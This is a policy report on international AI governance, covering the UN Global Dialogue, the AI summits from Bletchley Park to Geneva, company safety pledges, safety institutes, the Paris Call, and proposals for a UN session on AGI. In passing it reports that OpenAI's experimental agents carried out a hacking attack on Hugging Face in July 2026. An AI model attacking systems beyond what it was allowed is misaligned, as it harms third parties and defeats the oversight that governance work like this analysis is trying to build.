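The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They found that views were converging on narrowing the gap between countries, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. They also recorded calls to help poorer countries develop and govern AI themselves, as well as giving them access to AI products. But they wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", that is, on what to govern, what should come first, and which body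 should do it.

Human rights was a recurring theme in Geneva, but it may not have united the governments there. Three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! read the governments' statements and concluded that the subject divides them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The scholars may be right, but leaving a subject out of a short speech is not the same as opposing it, and no government had blocked the resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects. The split is also not simply between rich and poor countries, since Uruguay raised human rights and Japan did not.

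Their other criticism matters more for long-term risks. Many governments called for coordination in their statements but said very little about which forum should stop AI development from endangering peace and security. The scholars think access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped that Geneva would be "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments agreed on the UN Charter. It fell well short of that. The Dialogue is better compared with the Internet Governance Forum, which has lasted for years without making binding decisions. Joris de Mooij of New York University argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest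 common denominator.

### Paying for capacity

If most governments want capacity, someone has to pay for it. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments with financing and measurable progress. The resolution provides neither; it only encourages UN agencies to help within their existing resources and invites voluntary contributions to run the two bodies.

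Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which would seek 3 billion dollars in voluntary contributions to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Divided equally among the 118 countries that the Panel describes as absent from the main discussions, the fund would give each about 25 million dollars. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but it would employ 50 engineers at 100,000 dollars a year for five years. Even five engineers would allow a small ministry to test models in local languages and interpret incident reports from abroad.

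The 2024 advisory group also proposed a UN capacity network, which would link training centres in different countries so that they could share experts, computing time and data. It would cost less than the fund because many of the centres already exist, and the UN could set it up without a treaty. However, the network would only share what its members already have, and the poorest countries may have no centre to link, so they need the fund first.

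Both ideas are weakened by donors' tendency to favour projects with visible benefits, such as an AI tool for clinics. Donors may find a testing laboratory less attractive. Governments could reserve part of the fund for testing and incident response, which would partly reconcile their priorities with those of the groups that put safety first.

### The road to New York

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, as an input to the Compact's review that September. The resolution does not define a common understanding or explain how governments would agree on one. If they follow the UN's usual practice, they will seek consensus, and any determined government will again be able to hold out over a paragraph. The Assembly's president appointed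 the co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on 16 October, which gives them about six and a half months to prepare.

In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), De Mooij suggests that the co-chairs draw up a roadmap covering how they choose themes, how they run consultations and what those consultations should produce. They would build on the themes and coalitions from Geneva instead of starting again, and use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" throughout, not just as a presentation on the opening morning.

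This is sensible, but governments will still have to make a political choice about what to prioritise. The Panel's findings point towards testing of frontier models, safeguards for agents, children's safety and help for countries with little computing power. Governments' contributions before Geneva suggest which of these most of them will put first.

Timing is another obstacle. If the Panel's comprehensive report appears shortly before the Dialogue, as its preliminary one did, governments will have done most of their bargaining without it. The co-chairs could ask the Panel for a short brief by January on the two or three subjects where the evidence is strongest. Incident reporting would be a good subject, because a government that cares mainly about capacity needs warnings from abroad at least as much as one that builds its own models.

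## AI summits outside the United Nations

Before the UN's Global Dialogue first met in July 2026, individual governments had hosted four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Switzerland plans to host a fifth in 2027.

### How a host-led summit works

A government can hold an AI summit without a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It chooses the date, subject and guests. Its officials draft a statement, and each invited government decides whether to sign it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023 and held it less than five months later. By contrast, the General Assembly took a year to adopt the rules for the Summit of the Future.

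A government that dislikes a summit statement can refuse to sign it but cannot stop others from signing. The United States and Britain refused at the Paris summit, and 58 countries signed anyway. The drawback is that the companies building the technology may be based in a country that refuses.

Companies attend these summits as guests and can sign pledges there, though they cannot sign a General Assembly resolution. None of the summit texts, whether from states or companies, is legally binding.

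The summit series has no permanent secretariat. Each host pays for its own team, which disbands afterwards. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising its summit. After each summit, nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories kept their promises.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | Who stayed out | What companies promised |
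|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No country that attended | To let governments test new models before release |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too dangerous |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries at first, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | Nothing new and joint on frontier AI |
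| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | To share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Sunak invited China to Bletchley Park over the objections of some in his own party. The resulting declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, 28 countries and the EU signed it. The declaration is still the only text of the summit series in which the United States and China jointly put the dangers of frontier AI first.

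Ten governments, the EU and a group of leading companies, but not China, also agreed at the summit that governments should be able to test new models before release. In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that most of the large companies had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute this access. That November, the British and American institutes published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

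Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, mostly online, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither, although the Chinese company Zhipu joined the pledge companies made there.

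The ministers also committed to developing proposals on severe AI risks with companies, researchers and civil society in time for the Paris summit, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They aimed to agree on thresholds, meaning levels of risk that no developer should exceed without safeguards.

### Did companies keep the Seoul pledge?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies from Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China. The official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the government's additions had brought the total to 20 by 7 February 2025.

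Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company would say which severe risks it looks for, at what point a risk becomes intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that point. If it could not keep a model below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model at all, a promise that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also highlights. For example, a company might decide that none of its models may give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It would test a new model for this ability, add filters if the model had it, and test again. If people could still get past the filters, the company would have to hold the model back.

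Publishing is the easier half of the pledge to check. The second International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and METR's list also has 12. All 12 on METR's list had signed in Seoul, so about three in five signatories complied, including nearly all the largest American developers. The French company Mistral was among the signatories that had not. Some of the 12 were late. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six.

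The frameworks' content is less impressive. SaferAI, a French research group, graded all 12 in 2025 against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Even the best framework left out most of what an airline's regulator would expect, although SaferAI chose the criteria and a young industry would do badly on any scale based on aviation.

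Publishing is now mandatory in some places. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Such a law was easier to write because companies had already produced examples, and this may be the Seoul summit's most lasting effect.

It is much harder to establish whether companies would hold back a dangerous model. Some have delayed or restricted models over safety concerns, or added safeguards against misuse for biological weapons. These steps are consistent with the pledge, but the companies might have taken them without it. Each company also sets its own limits, runs most of the tests and can change the limits later. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable under competitive pressure,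 but it weakens the pledge in the situation where keeping it would be hardest.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to tell whether anyone has broken the pledge. The pledge covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it applied to the experimental model that did most of the hacking. Whether OpenAI broke it depends on whether the model had crossed one of OpenAI's own limits, and no outside body has the authority to decide that.

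The nearest thing to enforcement of summit commitments has been public complaint. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing the results of its safety tests. Google had published a short summary several weeks after the release. It maintained that it was honouring its commitments, and the parliamentarians had no way to get a ruling.

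### Paris and New Delhi

Governments and companies agreed in Seoul to define thresholds, or "red lines", at the Paris summit, according to TVC News, but they never did so. France, which co-chaired the Paris summit with India, called it the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the new name as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards getting people and businesses to adopt AI.

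Many more countries took part in the Paris summit than in the earlier ones. The statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) refers to participants from over 100 countries, covers only civilian uses of AI, and devotes little space to frontier risks. In the version reproduced in Start Magazine's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, the signatories only "note the voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits. Press counts of the signatories range from 58 to 61, probably because some governments signed late. *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, reports that the French presidency had said late signatures were possible.

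The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in Paris against excessive regulation and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley Park. That is a generous reading, since refusing alongside the United States also spared Britain a quarrel with its closest ally. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

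At the Paris summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for AI projects in the public interest, with an initial 400 million dollars. The foundation still exists, and in April 2026 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) welcomed its cooperation agreement with the Japanese company Sakana AI. However, Current AI was not set up to limit the risks of frontier models.

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first held in a developing country. The declaration stressed access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. The United States signed it, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He presumably did not see signing the declaration as a step towards such governance.

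The leading companies made two new promises in New Delhi, to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in languages other than English. Both are useful, but they are easier to keep than the Seoul pledge because neither would require a company to hold back a model. It is too early to say how far the companies have kept them.

### The safety institutes

A national AI safety institute is a government office whose staff test AI models and study how to test them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link these institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member of the network, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and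 the EU.

The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models to find out whether different teams would get the same results. Small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. A rule that bars models above a certain score is of little use if the score depends on who runs the test.

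Singapore led the second exercise, in which institutes put more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages to two openly available models. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The institutes also found that they could not rely on an AI model to grade the answers without human reviewers. The third exercise, in 2025, tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

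All three exercises were meant to improve methods, so the institutes did not certify any model as safe. They also have no power to demand access to unreleased models. The British and American institutes tested such models with the companies' permission.

The institutes are still the closest thing the summit series has to a permanent staff, because they keep working between summits regardless of the next host's theme. Political change has affected them, however. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of the new names includes the word "safety", although much of the testing continued.

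### From Evian to the Paris Call

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since 2025, companies can report how they follow the code through a common questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The answers make companies easier to compare, but each company reports on its own conduct.

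France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and on 17 June political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the summit in Evian. President Emmanuel Macron followed up on 9 November with a meeting of about 50 people, held in Paris and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also took part. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

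First, governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models, drawing on the institutes' network. The tests would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

Second, signatories promised to improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study whether they need a dedicated international mechanism. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

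The third is responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and make sure they can interrupt a model's operation. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

Six states signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which draws on the Canadian government's list, lists ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. They include OpenAI; Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier; and SaferAI, which had given the companies' frameworks poor marks. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers, but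 the Canadian list does not.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Canada and France were the only G7 members among the founding signatories. By 23 November, the Paris Call had 18 leaders and 11 AI industry signatories. The number of leaders had tripled in two weeks, while the number of companies had risen by one.

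### A call without deadlines

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or penalties. The Call also does not create an international authority that could order a company to suspend a model. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that the signatories did not settle how to stop a system that runs on many servers at once. It also reports that researchers and companies still disagree over access. Researchers want to examine models in depth, while companies reply that too much openness would expose trade secrets and weaknesses.

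CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Ministers had promised these limits in Seoul two and a half years earlier but had still not set them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

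The attack on Hugging Face suggests which promises would make a difference. An off switch would probably not have prevented it, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June and chose not to. A rule about when to stop would have been more useful, but the Call has none. The whistleblower channels might have helped if anyone inside the company had disagreed with the decision.

The public repository is probably the most promising part, because anyone could see which companies had published nothing in it. It would be less useful if each company could decide for itself which results are sensitive, because it could then publish the reassuring ones and withhold the rest.

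### Speed, access and who is left out

Macron supports such meetings because, he says, AI is advancing very fast and already poses "real risks to our collective security" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, and 111 days later it signed a text on reporting such incidents. No General Assembly summit has worked nearly that fast. The people who decide when to release a model were also at the meeting, whereas a UN ambassador can only ask his government to talk to them.

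The host decides whom to invite, which leaves most countries out. The 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park are about a seventh of the UN's membership. ABC Color's list of leaders for the November meeting included only one from Africa, Sierra Leone's, and none from Latin America.

The New Delhi summit showed that a host can invite nearly everyone, but the agenda changed as the number of signatories grew. The change may partly reflect what most governments want, since governments also put capacity first when the UN asked for their views. The hosts' interests also mattered, as France wanted investment in European AI and India wanted wider access to the technology. Because the series has no fixed agenda, each host can shape it around its interests, and commitments made under the previous host may be forgotten.

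The summits have also become less frequent. Seoul came about seven months after Bletchley Park, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. The next summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi. Macron's November meeting was not part of the regular series, and he may have called it partly because the next summit was so far away.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, just before or after the ITU's AI for Good summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that Swiss officials also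 want to set up "stable and effective processes" for international talks on AI governance.

The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also wants to hold a summit, and Macron supports her. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the centre of the G20, a group of large economies, when Britain chairs it in 2027. With so many hosts, companies could face overlapping sets of pledges and choose the least demanding.

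Before it drafts any new text, Switzerland could write to every company that signed in Seoul, New Delhi or Paris, ask what the company has done about each promise, and publish the replies and the names of companies that did not answer. The institutes could check the technical claims, at least for models they have access to. This would need no treaty and only a few staff. The United Arab Emirates could send the same letter a year later.

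## Proposals for a UN special session or summit on advanced AI

No government-hosted AI summit has had a mandate from the General Assembly. Since 2024, a group of futurists and AI researchers has been asking the Assembly to hold a special session on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The Assembly has not held one. Guterres took a quicker route in November 2026 by holding the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with Barbados, without asking the Assembly.

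### The expert report of 2025

In September 2024, 230 people from politics, business and universities signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024). They wanted a special session and a committee of willing states to draft a convention that might lead to a new UN agency. Later that year the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which is made up of the Assembly's former presidents, decided to convene a panel of experts on AGI. The panel's nine experts were advising a body with no powers under the UN Charter, so NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* gave their report too much authority.

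Jerome Glenn, who runs The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired the panel. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a supporter's blog post, quotes the panel's report at length. The panel thought many forms of AGI could emerge before the end of the decade. Governments need years to set up institutions, and companies racing one another will not wait for them. Some effects of AGI might be impossible to reverse, especially if people lost control of it, so a government that waited for proof might act too late. The panel also thought that doing nothing would likely mean losing benefits such as cures for cancer.

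This argument applies even if AGI is not certain to arrive by 2030, because even a modest chance of an irreversible accident would justify an early start. UNCPGA (2025), the Council's edition of the report, acknowledges that experts disagree about the date. The argument also assumes that a UN session would produce something that makes such an accident less likely.

The High-Level AGI Expert Panel wanted the UN General Assembly to discuss four proposals. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) mentions an international agency among them, but the report itself recommends only studying whether an agency would be feasible.

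| Proposal | What a special session could do | What would still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global observatory to track AGI research and warn governments | Create it by resolution, or give the task to the Scientific Panel | Money, and information that developers now keep to themselves |
| Certification of secure and trustworthy AGI | Ask experts to draw up a voluntary scheme | National laws that require a certificate |
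| UN framework convention on AGI | Set up a committee to negotiate it | Ratification by each state that joins |
| UN agency on AGI | Commission the feasibility study | A founding treaty and a budget |

A session could help most with the observatory, although the Scientific Panel has already taken on part of the observatory's work. A session could help least with certification, because even if governments agreed on what a certificate should mean, OpenAI could still release models without one until a government with power over the company required it.

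### The Club of Rome letter

On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome, a think tank best known for its 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, renewed the request in its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. The letter's 43 signatories include Glenn and the economist Kate Raworth, and most of them work on sustainability, economics or futures studies. The letter quotes warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, who know far more about AI but did not sign it.

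The signatories asked the Assembly's president to send the 2025 report to every member state and hold a briefing on it, as steps towards a special session. They also asked the Scientific Panel to form a working group on governing AGI. They did not want to wait for the Panel's findings because they thought it would need "a full year to produce initial results", by which time AI would have advanced by several generations. The Panel published its preliminary report three and a half months after the letter and its brief on losing control of AI agents in September, and a special session would have been unlikely to meet sooner.

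### Who could call a session

Any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to poll the others on holding a special session of the General Assembly. The Assembly's president cannot call one alone. If a majority of at least 97 states agrees within 30 days, the session should open within another 15 days, though governments usually prefer a later date. The special session on COVID-19 met in December 2020, almost nine months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and leaders took part mainly by recorded video.

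No government is known to have requested a UN special session on AGI. According to *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), the former presidents of the General Assembly discussed the report at a 2025 dinner for Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's new president. Glenn was still presenting the subject to them in May 2026.

A special session on AGI may well have enough votes. In February 2026, 117 states approved the members of the Scientific Panel over American objections, 20 more than are needed to call a special session. But the panel also studies the benefits of AI, and a session devoted to AGI would offer less to governments whose first concern is computing power or training.

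### Bridgetown, 23 November 2026

Guterres proposed his AI Risk Management Framework to governments on 22 September 2026, in his last speech to the Assembly's annual debate. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight. The Bridgetown summit followed 62 days later.

The organisers did not try to have governments negotiate a text. Two months would have been too short for 193 governments to do so, and without a mandate from the Assembly they had no agreed procedure. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg beforehand that a good result would be greater clarity about the practical parts of a framework. Governments could then take these up at the meetings planned for 2027. Head Topics reported that the organisers expected calls to action and pledges.

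More than 250 people took part, according to Berliner Zeitung, although the UN had at first expected 150. They came from governments, technology companies, universities and civil society. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Scientific Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit and that the United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state. President Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. The UN had also expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts, but it is unclear how many of them came.

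One of the two roundtables covered risk management, including how to evaluate models and learn from incidents, and the other covered access, inclusion and language. The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel had published a brief on testing AI in local languages. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the Panel, said that models work much worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and in Caribbean creoles. He added that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations for closing that gap.

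Military AI was not on the agenda, and it is also outside the mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Its omission probably made it easier for governments with advanced weapons programmes to send representatives. States also have separate talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and had just extended those talks to 2028. Guterres raised the subject in Bridgetown anyway. He said that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, and he repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. In July he had warned that the "same models and chips have moved into the battlefield" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). If he is right, a framework for civilian AI will not cover military use of the same models.

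The hosts closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although its title refers to safety, the part described in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also suggested that neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. Nobody made a firm financial commitment, and the closing statement names no donors for the Global Fund on AI.

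### What the framework would contain

Guterres described the framework as a "common foundation for AI safety". The Mexican newspaper Noroeste lists the framework's six elements. Most of them already have some counterpart in operation, but none of these counterparts is global.

| Element | Nearest thing now operating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves | Measures that apply to every developer |
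| Common approaches to testing | Joint exercises by the network of AI safety institutes | China, and most developing countries |
| Clear safeguards and standards | The G7's voluntary code of conduct; laws in the EU and some American states | Agreement between countries on what is enough |
| Basic transparency requirements | Incident-reporting laws in California and the EU | A duty to warn other countries |
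| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Tests by the British and American institutes, with the companies' permission | A right to test without permission |
| Support for countries to put all this into practice | A UN-backed network of 27 training centres | Money |

Guterres gave the figure of 27 centres in his opening speech (WAM, 2026). His advisory group proposed the network in 2024, so it is one part of the framework that has been put into practice.

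Gill wants a framework rather than a treaty or a regulation because countries will make different choices about AI and should be able to. One might license developers, while another that builds no models might test only the ones its hospitals buy. The framework would make these national approaches compatible. If Finland and Kenya used the same terms and comparable tests, a ministry in Barbados could understand both countries' results. For risks that remain after every precaution, Gill suggested insurance or preparing national services to cope when something goes wrong.

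There is also a political reason, which officials are less likely to volunteer: a treaty would take years to ratify, and the American government would almost certainly refuse to join.

Comparable tests and common terms can work without a treaty. Independent oversight is harder because an overseer has to see a model before its release, and a company can refuse unless a law requires it to give access. In practice, the framework would therefore depend on laws in the countries where the companies are based, or on other countries' rules for selling there.

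Prime Minister Mottley favours the second approach. Asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have an off switch for the company's models in an emergency, she said yes to both. She wants the switch to be a condition of sale. It would protect Barbados from a faulty model used by its own ministries, but it would do little against the agent in the question, which could attack the bank from servers in another country. Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could stop selling there and lose little revenue. Macron proposed something similar on a larger scale in his video message, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. If the whole European Union made that demand, few companies could afford to lose the market by refusing.

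### Who supports it, and what has happened since

Guterres was vague about how much he wanted from governments. In his speech to the summit, he called on them to "develop within the next year" a framework open to the whole world, according to Arab News. At the closing press conference, dpa-AFX reported, he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one, which would be much easier to do.

It is unclear which governments have formally endorsed either version. Two related texts have more support: the Paris Call and an appeal by Norway and Finland for control of frontier AI, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by November. The second is apparently the appeal described in UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI*, in which more than 20 mostly European leaders asked for mandatory safety measures in September. These leaders want more than Guterres has proposed. The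 United States and China did not support them, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had backed the Bridgetown appeal. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that President Trump had already told the Assembly in September, less than an hour after Guterres spoke, that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

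No government has publicly taken on drafting the framework. Guterres said he would urge his successor, whom states had not yet chosen, to give particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres's one-year deadline is 23 November 2027. Before then, governments can work on a text at the Global Dialogue in May, the Swiss summit in June and the review of the Global Digital Compact, which begins after the Assembly's new session opens in September. The G20 summit in Manchester, which Gill also mentioned, is in December, a few weeks after the deadline.

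### The trouble with defining AGI

The best argument for a meeting of leaders is that ministries within a government disagree about AI, and only the head of government can overrule them. For example, a trade ministry may want a company to release its model quickly, while a security ministry wants to test it first. However, leaders who agree to come also need to know what the meeting is about, and the term "AGI" does not make that clear.

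The Council of Presidents wrote, in the text that set up the 2025 panel, that AGI had no universally accepted definition and did not yet exist. The Club of Rome letter, however, says that the journal *Nature* has already announced early forms of it. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn describes AGI as able to edit its own code and so become ever more intelligent. By the following May he had divided AGI into three stages, and *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) defines the earliest as matching people in "diverse cognitive tasks". Many people would say that models already on sale do this. If a treaty restricted AGI without defining it, each company would choose a definition that its own model did not meet.

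States have argued for decades over a general definition of terrorism, and their draft of a comprehensive convention is still unfinished. Meanwhile, they have concluded more than a dozen treaties on particular acts, such as hijacking aircraft and taking hostages. An AI session could work the same way. Leaders could agree that any model able to break into a hospital's network without human help should be tested independently, even if they had not decided whether the model is generally intelligent. Experts would still need to set the capability threshold, the level of ability at which testing is required, but they can measure hacking skill far more easily than general intelligence.

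This answer works better for a session on advanced AI than for one on AGI alone. Gill stresses that ordinary models, as well as frontier ones, can do harm wherever people use them without safeguards. Governments with no AI industry would have more reason to attend a session that included those risks.

### Whether the UN is too slow

By the panel's own timeline, its most ambitious proposal may take effect too late. If the Assembly agreed early in 2027 to hold a special session and moved as fast as it did over COVID-19, talks on a convention could open that December. Even the 1992 climate convention, which governments finished quickly, took 37 months from the first day of talks to enter into force. At that speed, an AGI convention would take effect in January 2031, just after the decade in which the panel thinks AGI could arrive. As a framework convention, it would then contain only general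 aims.

The need for speed is a reason to begin with measures that require no ratification. For example, a special session could ask states to tell each other about serious AI incidents within 72 hours, and any government that agreed could start immediately. The panel could still fairly argue that a late convention is better than none, and that AGI may take longer than it fears. Negotiations can also affect conduct before a treaty is in force, because companies start preparing for rules they expect.

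Governments that want to move faster do not have to wait for the others. At the first Global Dialogue, Baerbock said that governments did not need a structure agreed by all 193 member states before acting to protect children from AI. Likewise, a few dozen countries could adopt common AI tests next year, with or without a special session, and let the rest join later.

### If Washington and Beijing stay away

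A session without the two leading AI powers could do little about frontier models. Any limit on training AI models that the other 191 governments voted for would apply to only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

American opposition goes beyond Trump's tone. When the Assembly voted on the Scientific Panel, the American delegate said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, according to InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). China voted for the Panel, so it might attend a session, but attending would not commit it to anything.

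The history of Cold War arms control, which supporters of a session cite as a precedent, offers less support for a UN role than they suggest. Glenn argues that shared fear of a nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it, and Guterres made a similar comparison in September, as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports. But Washington and Moscow negotiated their main arms limits with each other. Even the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came to the General Assembly only after the two had agreed on most of the draft, though the Assembly's endorsement then helped to win over other countries.

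The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, although Trump rejects any global scheme. If they settle what counts as a serious incident, a special session could extend that definition to the rest of the world, and neither power would have to accept a rule it had not helped to write. Without such an agreement, other governments could still use a session to organise help after cyberattacks or to set common conditions for selling AI in their markets, but it would be unlikely to slow work at AI laboratories in California.

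### Whether the Global Dialogue is enough

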